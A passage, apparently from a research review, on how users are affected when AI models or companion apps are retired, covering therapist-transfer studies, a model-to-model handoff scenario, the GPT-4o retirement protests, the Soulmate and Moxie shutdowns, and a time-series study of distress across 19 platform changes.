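These results are encouraging, but everyone in the study had agreed to continue with a new therapist. Zimmermann had no data on the patients who refused and left, who may have been most upset by the loss. A similar study of AI users would miss anyone who quit when the model changed.

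Thompson and Marmarosh (2016), in *Working with Transfer Clients*, cite research from 1979 and 1986 that found dropout rates as high as 69% after a transfer. Many clients also drop out without being transferred. In another of Zimmermann's studies, which covered 707 patients of trainee therapists, a patient with average symptoms had about a 31% chance of dropping out. The figures come from different clinics and decades, so the gap between them does not measure the harm that transfers do.

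Other studies have found mixed effects on symptoms. In one that Zimmermann summarises, transferred clients became less content for a while but were no worse off than other clients by the end of treatment. In another, with only 35 clients, distress was more likely to rise in men and in people who tend to avoid closeness. *Examining Differences in Treatment Duration, Outcomes, and Therapeutic Alliance* (Shaw, Ko and colleagues, 2023) found that transferred adults improved less than other adults at a training clinic, while transferred children did about as well as other children.

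A change of clinician may even help some people. Within a year, 78 of 328 clients at two community mental health centres in the American Midwest lost the clinician they saw most often. Compared with clients whose clinician stayed, those who lost theirs became more anxious if they had started with low or moderate anxiety, but improved more if they had started with very poor mental health. The researchers had not expected the greater improvement, and the study cannot explain it.

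Better evidence comes from a Dutch trial, though it tested planned changes of therapist rather than therapists leaving. In *A randomized controlled trial testing the effects of sequential psychotherapy in depression*, Miggiels, ten Klooster and colleagues (2026) studied 163 people whose depression had not responded to a first course of therapy. They randomly assigned each person to keep the same therapist, get a new one, or get both a new therapist and a new type of therapy. According to HCPLive's *Switching Therapists for Psychotherapy Offers No Advantage in MDD* (2026), symptoms fell modestly, with no significant difference between the three groups. So a planned change seems to do little harm to people whose therapy was not working. Many of the users who protested about GPT-4o were happy with it, and the trial doesn't cover people like them.

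### Preparation and joint sessions

In *Creating a Safety Net*, Clark, Cole and Robertson (2014) interviewed clients who had successfully moved to a new trainee therapist. The clients described a gradual process in which their therapist told them about the change in advance and responded to their feelings about it, and then they had sessions with both therapists for a period before continuing with the new one. Thompson and Marmarosh add that clients found it useful when the new therapist and the clinic helped them with their anxiety, sadness or anger. In their own study of trainees, the new relationship developed more smoothly when the trainee felt that the client and the previous therapist had dealt with the ending properly.

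Clark and other colleagues had earlier studied which clients stayed in therapy after a transfer. Zimmermann reports that those who stayed had missed fewer sessions before the transfer and had more joint sessions with both therapists. The researchers recommended at least four joint sessions. But a client who is already losing interest will probably skip joint sessions too, so the joint sessions may not be why the others stayed. The interviews have a similar weakness because they left out clients whose transfer failed.

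An AI company could offer something like a joint session by keeping the old model available alongside the new one for a few weeks. Users could then compare the two models' answers and go back to the old model if the new one upset them.

### A handoff between two models

Suppose Marta, who is 26, has talked to the same assistant most evenings for a year. Early on, she mentioned that she had stopped harming herself two years before. Later conversations revealed that the urge returns when she sleeps badly, that she then writes short messages late at night, and that calling her sister helps. She asked the assistant not to open with a crisis-line number, because that makes her close the app. The company replaces the model on Wednesday, the day before her first appointment with a counsellor.

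What Marta has said could reach the new model through stored memory, exported chats she gives it, or saved instructions, which are notes she writes and the product adds to every conversation. Products differ, but the table shows what each method would probably carry over.

| I-PASS item | What the new model needs | Stored memory | Exported chats | Saved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | She has not harmed herself for two years, but is at more risk when she sleeps badly | The past self-harm, perhaps without a date | The evidence, but no assessment | Only if she wrote it, and it may be out of date |
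| Patient summary | Her history, what helps and what she has asked for | A short version | Everything she typed | Whatever she chose to include |
| Action list | Ask how Thursday's appointment went | Perhaps the appointment, but not the task | The appointment, somewhere in a long text | Probably nothing |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If she writes short messages late at night, ask how she is and suggest calling her sister | Usually lost, unless she spelled it out | Only as a pattern across many chats | Carried over if she wrote it as a rule |
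| Synthesis by receiver | Restate the plan so that she can correct it | Missing | Missing | Missing |

A person's history carries over best. The severity of their illness is harder to pass on because assessing it takes judgement and the assessment has to be current. A stored line such as "has a history of self-harm" could describe someone who has been well for ten years or someone who relapsed last week.

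The missing contingency plan is the most dangerous gap. Marta never told the assistant what to do when she writes "can't sleep, whatever" at one in the morning. The old model happened to respond well to messages like that. Memory software often looks for stored passages that resemble the new message, and this one doesn't resemble a conversation about self-harm, so the new model might reply with tips for falling asleep.

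Marta could fill some of the gaps herself if she knew about the change in advance. While the old model was still available, she could ask it for a summary under the five headings, then correct the summary and save it. She could then give it to the new model and ask what the model would do if she sent short messages late at night. A good answer would show that the new model could use the summary, but not that it would respond the same way in a real conversation three months later. This also leaves the patient to organise her own handoff, possibly in a week when she is sleeping badly.

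Even a perfect summary would not transfer responsibility. The night doctor becomes responsible for the girl with pneumonia at six o'clock, but nobody at the AI company takes over Marta's case, because nobody there was responsible for it before.

### Passing on information without the relationship

I-PASS can work without any bond between patient and doctor. The warning about oxygen can protect the girl with pneumonia even if she doesn't like the night doctor. Marta's safety depends more on her relationship with the new model, because a relapse will only come up if she chooses to mention it.

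The German therapy patients' alliance ratings fell even though they stayed at the same clinic and continued the same type of treatment. Better notes might have saved them from repeating their story, but they would still have been talking to someone new. Having the whole history was not enough for Cheng Yu, the restaurant owner in Shandong, either. The patients' ratings recovered within a few sessions, which suggests that people can build a new relationship fairly quickly. But a therapist can talk with a client about missing the previous therapist, and nobody knows whether a similar conversation with a new model would help.

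Passing on good information can even make a new model seem stranger. If Marta doesn't know about the change, an assistant that suddenly sounds different and mentions her self-harm may alarm her. Thompson and Marmarosh advise therapists to bring up the previous therapist themselves, because clients may hesitate to. Similarly, a product could tell users that the model has changed, show them what it has kept about them and ask whether that is still correct.

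### When memory passes on mistakes

Starmer and colleagues describe both omissions and false information as common in handoffs. Suppose Marta once asked for help with a short story about a girl who starves herself, and the memory software saved this as a fact about Marta. The old model might have had the story as well as the note, and so disregarded the note. The new model might have only the note and treat every question about dinner as a sign of an eating disorder. Saved facts can also go out of date. If Marta relapses and tells only her sister, the memory will still record that she stopped two years ago.

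Transcripts pose another risk because they contain the old model's replies. Suppose the old model once agreed with Marta that she didn't need to tell the counsellor about her self-harm. Language models tend to continue in the style and direction of the text they receive, so a new model given that transcript is more likely to repeat the bad advice. For the same reason, loading old chats can make a new model sound more like the lost companion.

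Deleting everything would remove the mistakes, but also the warning that Marta has harmed herself before. It would be safer to keep facts about her separate from the old model's advice, date each fact, and let her correct the facts before the new model uses them. On the ward, the I-PASS readback similarly lets the day doctor correct the night doctor's understanding before going home.

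## What users report after losing a model or companion

There is no register of people who have lost an AI model like the one Norway keeps of every change of GP. Most of what researchers know comes from users' own accounts on X, on Reddit and in questionnaires. Many of these accounts concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT twice.

### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. By Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch broadcast, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. Free users stayed on GPT-5.

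From September, ChatGPT could route emotional conversations to another model, so even subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o did not always get it. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February, 641 days after its release.

Users had no warning when they lost the model in August, and about two weeks' notice before its retirement the following February. They still protested, and posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, above their August level. But the campaign had had six months to organise by then, so the number of posts is weak evidence of whether the notice made the loss easier to bear.

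### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% showed what Lai calls relational attachment, such as describing the model as a friend or mourning it. About 13% showed that the user depended on it for work, and 6% showed both. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

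People who depended on GPT-4o for work had spent months learning how to word requests for it and had built routines around its answers. One creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Users who were attached to it wrote about it as a particular someone. One, whose companion was called Rui, explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished they could have said goodbye.

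Many posts also objected to having no say. Lai used word lists to find posts that complained of losing a choice and posts that made claims about rights, such as consent or a voice in decisions. Among posts that clearly complained about losing a choice, 31% also made a claim about rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The figure was 52% among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Lai suggests that people resist a change more when someone openly takes a freedom away. However, the two measures partly overlap, because objecting to losing a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

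Grief language appeared in about 15% of the posts that complained about choice and 14% of those that didn't, so users seem to have been upset about two different things. Consulting them first might have addressed the complaint about choice, but it would not have stopped the person who missed Rui from missing him.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

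| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Shared history comes last, which fits what OpenAI had taken away: the model, not the stored chats and memories.

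Users made a specific demand in nearly half of the posts. In 46% of these posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked it to keep or restore access. In about 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, including the routing of emotional conversations. In 12%, they asked for a fairer transition, with more notice, time to migrate or a better substitute. Under 4% of the posts asked for long-term preservation, for example by publishing the model so that people could run it themselves, and about 1% asked for compensation or some other remedy.

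Only 2% of the posts were mainly about switching to something else. Wu takes this to mean that users doubted that any replacement would be good enough. However, someone who had switched happily had little reason to keep using the hashtag. The percentages are also approximate. So far, one person has checked the models' sorting, on a sample of 200 posts and for the reasons only, and agreed with it moderately well.

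### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all on X. Naito found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI runs its service. One Japanese user said they had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

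Naito's explanation is that people in Japan tend to define themselves through their relationships, while people in Western countries see themselves as more independent. The study did not test this explanation. Its method also probably widened the gap, because unclear posts went into the more emotional category, and posts with an unclear emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Even so, a company that reads only English-language complaints could badly misjudge how users elsewhere react to a change.

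### Partners on Reddit

The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 27,000 members, who discuss their relationships with AI partners of any gender. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Around 17% of these posts were about coping with model updates and loss.

ChatGPT came up as a companion in 37% of all the posts, and Replika, an app built for companionship, in under 2%. Replika users have their own community, which may partly explain the difference. More members said their relationship began unintentionally while they were using AI for something else, often work, than said they had looked for one. Companies therefore cannot assume that only users of companion apps will grieve.

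One member had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for the subscription needed to get GPT-4o back. Another described the week without it as "crushing" and the day it returned as one of the five best of their life. A third reported getting a reply from GPT-5 that said it was not the same being as their companion and would not pretend to be. A language model's statements about its own identity are weak evidence, but this reply made the loss harder for the user to deny.

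Others managed the handoff themselves and kept their companion through the change. One member said that they and their companion "never lost each other" in the move to GPT-5, and credited saved conversations, custom instructions and a small daily ritual. Members also advised each other to ask the old model to describe its own style, then save the description and give it to the new model. The member who was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5" knew that others had managed the transfer.

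Overall, 25% of the posts described a clear benefit from AI companionship and 3% a clear harm, while nearly 10% mentioned emotional dependence. These were the most popular posts in a group that exists to support such relationships, and people who had a bad experience may have left the group. A language model classified the posts, and its labels had only moderate agreement with those of a second model.

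### When the whole service closes

Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023, lost the whole app, whereas GPT-4o users still had ChatGPT after the model was gone. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. To reach them in time, she obtained ethics approval from her university within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American.

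Most of these users described the loss as a death, metaphorically or literally. They knew the companion was not a real person but said their feelings about the connection were real. Many worked out with the companion what to do about the closure, and most saved its personality so they could recreate it on another platform. According to Lai's summary of Banks's findings, users who saw the companion as portable could try to bring it back elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned a permanent death.

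Lai found few such moves among the #keep4o posts and argues that GPT-4o's users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. Another, simpler explanation is that protest was a reasonable strategy for GPT-4o's users but not for Soulmate's. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o and had already done so once, whereas Soulmate was closing whatever its users did.

Even when a company offers a way to move a companion to another app, users may doubt that it will be the same companion. When Chinese platforms dropped their companion features in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen did so immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers are not connected, and that users suspected the transferred characters would not be the ones they knew.

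Children have lost companions too. Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten that told jokes, played games and talked with them about their feelings. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), Embodied expected every Moxie to stop working within days, because the robot depended on AI software on the company's servers, and would not offer refunds. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company has no money left and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can.

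AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reports that Embodied gave parents a letter to help them break the news to their children. Some parents offered to pay subscription fees far higher than any Embodied had considered, and others suggested publishing the robot's software, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. Embodied released OpenMoxie, a replacement for its servers that families can run at home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told families to install a final update before the servers shut down, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. It offered no technical support and referred anyone with questions to a Reddit forum. Whether a child could keep using the robot therefore depended on having an adult at home who could set up the software.

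*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) studied Embodied's announcements and users' reactions online. It concluded that the company had no structured way of ending the relationship, which left parents to deal with the emotional and technical work. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 people in the United States and found that they held the company, parents, developers and government jointly responsible for the children's distress. Views varied with respondents' politics and whether they had children.

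A new robot might not have helped every child. In heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, a psychologist named Kern warned that any change of habit puts autistic children under great stress, so swapping Moxie for another robot would not work. Kern was giving a clinical judgment rather than reporting a finding about Moxie's owners. The videos and surveys do not show how the children were doing a month later, or how many had stopped playing with the robot before the company closed.

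### Why the same update hits people differently

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines why some users grieve while others are indifferent. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the texts instead of starting with a hypothesis. A language model sorted through 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities and picked out 86,551 that seemed to be about the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI companion. The researchers then read about 800 posts closely. The count of 86,551 is probably far too high. When two of the researchers read 500 random posts, only 50 were about an ending, which would suggest about 31,000 in all.

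Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. They described a partner who had started on ChatGPT and was "now running in Kindroid", a companion app, or said a company was tearing their companion apart. Three other beliefs also seemed to shape their reactions.

Users' reactions depended partly on how human they considered the companion. People who used a name, "he" or "she", and words like "soulmate" wrote about heartbreak, while people who wrote "it" were more likely to be annoyed and asked whether anyone else was having the same problem.

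Users' responses also varied with whether they thought the change could be undone. Those who hoped to reverse it often tried one repair after another. One user kept loading archived letters and conversations into the chat, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Users who believed the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on, to another companion or to something else.

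Users also differed over who had caused the change. Those who blamed the company tended to see the companion as intact but "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and looked for ways around the restrictions. Those who thought the companion itself had changed rarely tried to fix it, and some treated its new coldness as a decision they had to respect.

The findings suggest that uncertainty prolongs distress, and that a company doesn't help users by leaving it unclear whether an old model might return. But each post captures only one moment. Someone who still has hope could ask for help with a repair in August, then write a farewell in November, which people usually do after giving up hope. In that case, the belief that the loss was final would be a stage of recovery rather than its cause.

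### Is it grief?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between young children and their carers. Someone who is attached to another person seeks their company, turns to them for comfort, gains the confidence to face the rest of life and suffers when separated from them. Users describe all of this. One wrote that GPT-4o calmed them down whenever they felt depressed. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI with borderline personality disorder said easy conversations with a companion left them more energy for talking to human friends. The member who called the week without GPT-4o crushing said it felt as if "my heart was ripped from my chest".

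Attachment theory describes the user's side of the bond well, although the model cannot return the attachment. It explains little about the 13% of posts in Lai's study that showed dependence on GPT-4o for work. Losing a favourite tool frustrates a craftsman and slows his work for a while, but we would not normally call it bereavement.

Ambiguous loss is the family researcher Pauline Boss's term for a loss that people cannot confirm or complete. Relatives of a missing person experience one kind. Families of people with dementia experience another, because the person is still there but no longer seems to be the one they knew. A version swap closely resembles this second kind. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 added to the ambiguity, because it gave users good reason to think in February 2026 that protest might work again.

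The closure of Soulmate was less ambiguous. Moxie falls in between, because Embodied told families it was still looking for a long-term home for the robot.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) takes almost the opposite view. It describes the loss of a retired model as abrupt, absolute and unannounced, with no possibility of reunion, and holds that nothing in human or animal life has the same structure. Many people experienced 7 August 2025 that way, but GPT-4o came back within days, its final retirement came with two weeks' notice, and Soulmate's users had time to prepare. A sudden accidental death is also abrupt, absolute and unannounced. Ordinary bereavement has no close parallel, however, to so many strangers losing the same companion on the same day.

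The best description of these users' experience may be disenfranchised grief, the researcher Kenneth Doka's term for grief that other people do not accept as legitimate. Some people meet this reaction after the death of a pet or a former partner. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI received a message asking if they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot. About 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to such treatment, including claims that GPT-4o's users were addicted or delusional. Banks told Syracuse University that if others do not recognise these losses, people may go through deep grief "with no support". Soulmate's users supported each other in online forums.

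These studies don't establish whether the grief is as severe as grief for a person, because none of them used the questionnaires psychologists have for measuring grief. When a user writes that a friend has died, we learn how they understand the loss, but not whether they are sleeping, eating and going to work.

### Users who did not mind

The larger studies were unlikely to find many people who prefer GPT-5, because such people have no reason to post under #keep4o. Users who took the change calmly appear mostly in passing. Lai quotes one user who asked the others not to hate GPT-5, and another who was thinking of getting used to Gemini, Google's assistant. In Naito's English sample, 62% of the posts showed no attachment, and one judged the new model better than the old at some tasks and worse than competitors at others. A few of Soulmate's users told Banks that they were only disappointed.

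People who chose to leave report the clearest relief. One user in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, came out in daily life and then ended the relationship. They wrote that it hurt, but that they had "a chance to truly live my life". Another user set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and relied on other people for help in following them. But a married father who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in its fantasy world felt empty afterwards.

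Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on. Control over the ending may well help, but people usually leave when they are ready to, so these users might have coped better even if the ending had been forced on them.

### How common is it?

The posts don't show how many users were upset. Wu counted 6,270 accounts posting under the hashtag over eight months, fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But most people who are unhappy about a product never join a campaign, and some of the worst affected may have stayed silent or closed their accounts.

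The percentages from different studies do not settle it either. Of all the posts Wu could classify, including those that gave no reason, about 15% cited trust or a relationship. Lai found attachment in 27% of posts, and Naito in 38% of English posts and 78% of Japanese ones. All three studied public reactions to the same model, but they covered different dates and languages and defined attachment differently. Each figure is also a share of posts, not of people. In Wu's collection the average account posted about ten times, so a few very active users could strongly affect the result.

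The accounts do show that people lose different things. Rui's partner lost a companion, the creative professional lost a way of working, and many of the protesters felt they had lost a say. These losses call for different remedies. To find out how common each loss is, a company would have to survey a random sample of users before and after a retirement, including people who never complained.

### Designing an ending

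No major companion platform had a deliberate way of ending a relationship when Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote their paper. They propose four principles, each with sketches of how an app might apply it:

- **Closure:** the app makes clear that the relationship is over, and lets the user decide when to end it where possible.
- **Restoration:** it gives the user room to mourn, then turns their attention to what comes next.
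- **Practice:** it presents role-play as rehearsal for real conversations, with a clear label and an exit button.
- **Relatedness:** it encourages the user to contact people they know.

In the sketches, the companion is a small cloud, because clouds form and disappear. When a shy user manages to approach a friend, the app suggests that this might be a good time to finish. The companion says that the skills the user has practised will stay with them. Later screens list the user's achievements and offer help writing a message to a friend.

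Nobody has tested these designs, and the study gives grounds for caution. Some of the distressed users it covers believed their companion had broken up with them. A cloud that announces the end of the relationship could produce the same feeling, particularly in someone who had just found the courage to speak to a classmate. The researchers also acknowledge that some people turn to AI because human relationships are out of reach, and that others may prefer it. An app that keeps steering these people towards friends could remind them again of what they lack.

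The paper's more practical suggestions do not require the company to decide what kind of relationship a user should have. Before an update, the company could assess how users will probably understand the change. It could let them export their conversations in a readable format. It could also run the old and new models side by side for a time, as Naito recommends too. For someone who believes that a companion will die on the last day, the overlap is also a countdown. But Soulmate's users spent their last days making plans with their companions and saving what they could. GPT-4o's users had no such time in August 2025.

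## Changes in distress measured across 19 platform changes

To learn whether a whole community became more distressed, researchers have to compare it before and after a change, preferably across many changes. Users' accounts of losing GPT-4o or Soulmate can't show this. Do and colleagues compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of the 30 changes on their list. On average, language expressing anxiety and stress became more common as soon as a change took effect, and language expressing suicidal thoughts probably did too. The increases tended to be larger when users lost something their relationship depended on, and expressions of loneliness increased more when the company offered no practical help.

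### What changed and why

To build the list, the researchers began with 152 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They searched the news for each app's name with words such as "retire", "ban" and "shut down", then ran a second search for services that had already closed. Sixteen of the final 19 platforms were built for companionship or mental health, and the other three, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi, were general assistants.

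The researchers recorded what users lost separately from why they lost it, because similar changes can have very different causes. Companies made 15 of the changes for safety or to comply with rules, 11 for commercial or organisational reasons and five during product development; one change had two reasons. Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Embodied shut down Moxie because a funding round collapsed. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o as part of launching GPT-5.

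The broad "safety or compliance" category includes both Character.AI's removal of some characters after copyright claims, which had little to do with protecting users, and all five restrictions on what users could talk about. Such a restriction may protect some teenagers from serious harm and still upset many other users. The study measures users' distress but doesn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

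### Four risk factors

Do and colleagues scored each change as high or low on four factors, using only facts a company could know before making the change.

A change scores high on relational discontinuity if it removes or severely restricts something users relied on to keep up the relationship. Replika's removal of erotic role-play scored high. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering scored low, because users still had the same model and features.

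A change scores high on population vulnerability if it directly affects people known in advance to be at greater risk, such as the young children who owned Moxie. A change to a general app does not score high just because some of the app's users are lonely.

A communication deficit means the company did not properly explain beforehand what would change, for whom and when. Some Chai users learned about new limits only when they ran into them. Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, which the researchers counted as adequate.

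A transition-support deficit means the company offered no practical help. Refunds, temporary access to an old model or a farewell conversation would count as help, but an apology would not. Inflection scored low because it gave Pi's users a way to export their conversations, while Soulmate scored high.

| What users lost | Changes | High relational discontinuity | Vulnerable users | Inadequate notice | No practical help |
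|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model | 11 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The earlier behaviour of the model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat time or history | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Permitted topics | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| One way of reaching the service | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **22** | **9** | **20** | **22** |

Three of the four changes to a model's behaviour, including Character.AI's switch to PipSqueak 2, scored low on relational discontinuity because users could still do everything they could do before. Unlike relational continuity in medicine, this score doesn't depend on how people experience the change. Do and colleagues chose this definition so that companies could assess a change in advance, but readers can learn little about ordinary version swaps from the results on relational discontinuity.

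### How the model separates a jump from a trend

The researchers collected posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They had enough data for 19 changes, with 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities, such as r/CharacterAI and r/Replika. They used software to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, then calculated the daily share that expressed each one. They also used a list of words common in grief communities to score how positive and how emotionally intense the language was.

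Simply comparing the average before a change with the average afterwards could mislead, because distress may already have been rising. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT became more frequent from May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Do and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series. This kind of model estimates the trend before the change, extends it past the day of the change and measures how far the later days depart from it. For a single change, it looks like this:

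expected level on day t = a + bt + controls + D(J + St)

The number of days since the platform change is t, which is negative beforehand. The usual level of distress is a, and the existing trend is b. J is the immediate jump in distress, and S is the change in its daily slope. D is 0 before the platform change and 1 from that day on, so J and S apply only from then on. If J is positive and S is negative, distress jumps and then falls relative to the old trend.

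The controls are the same measures from three other Reddit communities, r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa. If a celebrity's suicide led people all over Reddit to write about suicide in the week that an app changed, the share would probably rise in r/mentalhealth too, and the model would attribute less of the rise to the app.

The model estimates the jumps in distress after all 19 platform changes together. It treats each jump as the average jump, adjusted for the four risk factors, plus a deviation specific to that change. When a community provides little data, its estimate relies more on what happened after similar changes elsewhere.

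### The average jump

The table gives the main results, with the coefficients and their intervals converted to percentages. A 95% interval is the range in which the true value lies with 95% probability, if the model is right.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average change, compared with the earlier trend | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
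| | Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| High relational discontinuity, compared with low | Suicidal expression | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| No transition support, compared with some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |

Odds are the share of posts that express something divided by the share that don't. The coefficient for suicidal expression is 0.1092, and e^0.1092 is 1.115, so the odds rise by 11.5%. If 1.00% of a community's posts express suicidal thoughts on a normal day, the odds are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 1.115 gives 0.01127, which is a share of about 1.11%. In a community with 10,000 posts and comments a day, that would be about 111 instead of 100.

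The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, so the data are compatible with a small fall, though a rough calculation from the interval gives about a 96% chance of a real rise. Do and colleagues kept the result because they used a different test, selecting effects so that at most 5% should have the wrong sign (a reported rise that is really a fall, or the reverse). Twenty-two effects passed, so about one may have the wrong sign, and nobody can tell which. The intervals for 15 of the 22 include zero.

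The average jumps in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant. Language about grief became more intense, but the uncertainty interval for that change also includes zero. After its initial jump, stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the jump in about two weeks.

### What made some changes worse

The 45.6% for relational discontinuity compares the shift in the odds of suicidal expression after high-discontinuity platform changes with the shift after low-discontinuity ones, so it doesn't mean that suicidal expression rose by 45.6%. If the 19 changes had the same mix of high and low scores as the full list of 30, the model would imply that the odds rose by about 23% after a high-discontinuity change and fell by about 15% after a low-discontinuity one, with the other factors at their average. If 1.00% of posts contained suicidal expression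 before the change, the share afterward would be 1.23% with high discontinuity and 0.85% with low.

A minor but annoying update could easily reduce the share of posts expressing suicidal thoughts if hundreds of people came to complain about it. There is no obvious reason such an update would reduce the thoughts themselves.

High relational discontinuity was also associated with larger jumps in stress and depression, but both intervals include zero. The language of grief was more positive after these changes, which seems to contradict the other results. People may have been sharing fond memories. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that posts classified as joyful increased after Replika removed erotic role-play. When they looked more closely, they found mostly jokes, irony, ways around the filter, and affectionate or nostalgic posts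 about the old companion.

The jump in the odds of loneliness was 49.2% larger after changes without transition support than after changes with it. The gap then shrank by 3.8% a day, so it would have closed in ten or eleven days. This suggests that offering exports or temporary access to an old model may help users, but doesn't prove it, because companies that offered such help may also have treated users better in other ways. The study also counts any single form of help as support, so it cannot show whether an export works better than a farewell period.

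Inadequate communication made no detectable difference to the immediate jump in any outcome. Depression rose by an extra 1.4% a day afterwards, which would add up to about a fifth over two weeks, but the interval includes zero. A week's notice counted as adequate, so the comparison is roughly between a little warning and none, and it can't show whether three months would be better than a week. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's feelings of loss.

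Announcements also complicate the timing. Users knew about GPT-4o's final retirement two weeks ahead, and #keep4o posting in Wu's collection closely followed such events. If an analysis set day 0 at the retirement, it would count those two weeks of reactions as part of the normal baseline, and the jump on the day would understate the full effect. This should make advance notice look more helpful than it is, yet the estimates showed no immediate benefit.

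Vulnerable populations showed no larger response, but this is weak evidence that children and teenagers coped well. When Character.AI restricted users under 18, everyone else could keep posting as before. If teenagers wrote only a tenth of a community's posts, even a large rise in their distress would barely change the daily average.

### Few changes, chosen partly for the backlash

Nineteen changes is a small sample for testing four factors at once. If the sample had the same mix of scores as the full list, only about five of the 19 changes scored low on relational discontinuity, and one unusual case among them could have shifted the result considerably. The factors also overlap with the type of change. All 11 withdrawals scored high on relational discontinuity, so the study can't easily separate its effect from the other effects of a service closing.

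The list probably exaggerates the average change in distress because it leaves out version swaps that nobody complained about. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, avoided this by studying new models from six companies whether or not anyone had complained. They classified Reddit posts from before and after each release as positive, negative or neutral towards the model.

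The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5, the largest rise after any OpenAI release, but across all OpenAI releases it fell by an average of 0.5 points. The negative share fell by 10.5 points after Claude 4, mainly because people liked the coding tool that became widely available with it. A typical release therefore does not provoke a backlash, and an average over all version swaps would probably show a smaller increase in distress than Do and colleagues found.

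People can dislike a product without being distressed. The largest rise in negative posts, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek R1, partly because so many people wanted to try the model and couldn't access it. A release may also leave the old model available, so users haven't lost it yet.

### What the classifiers detect

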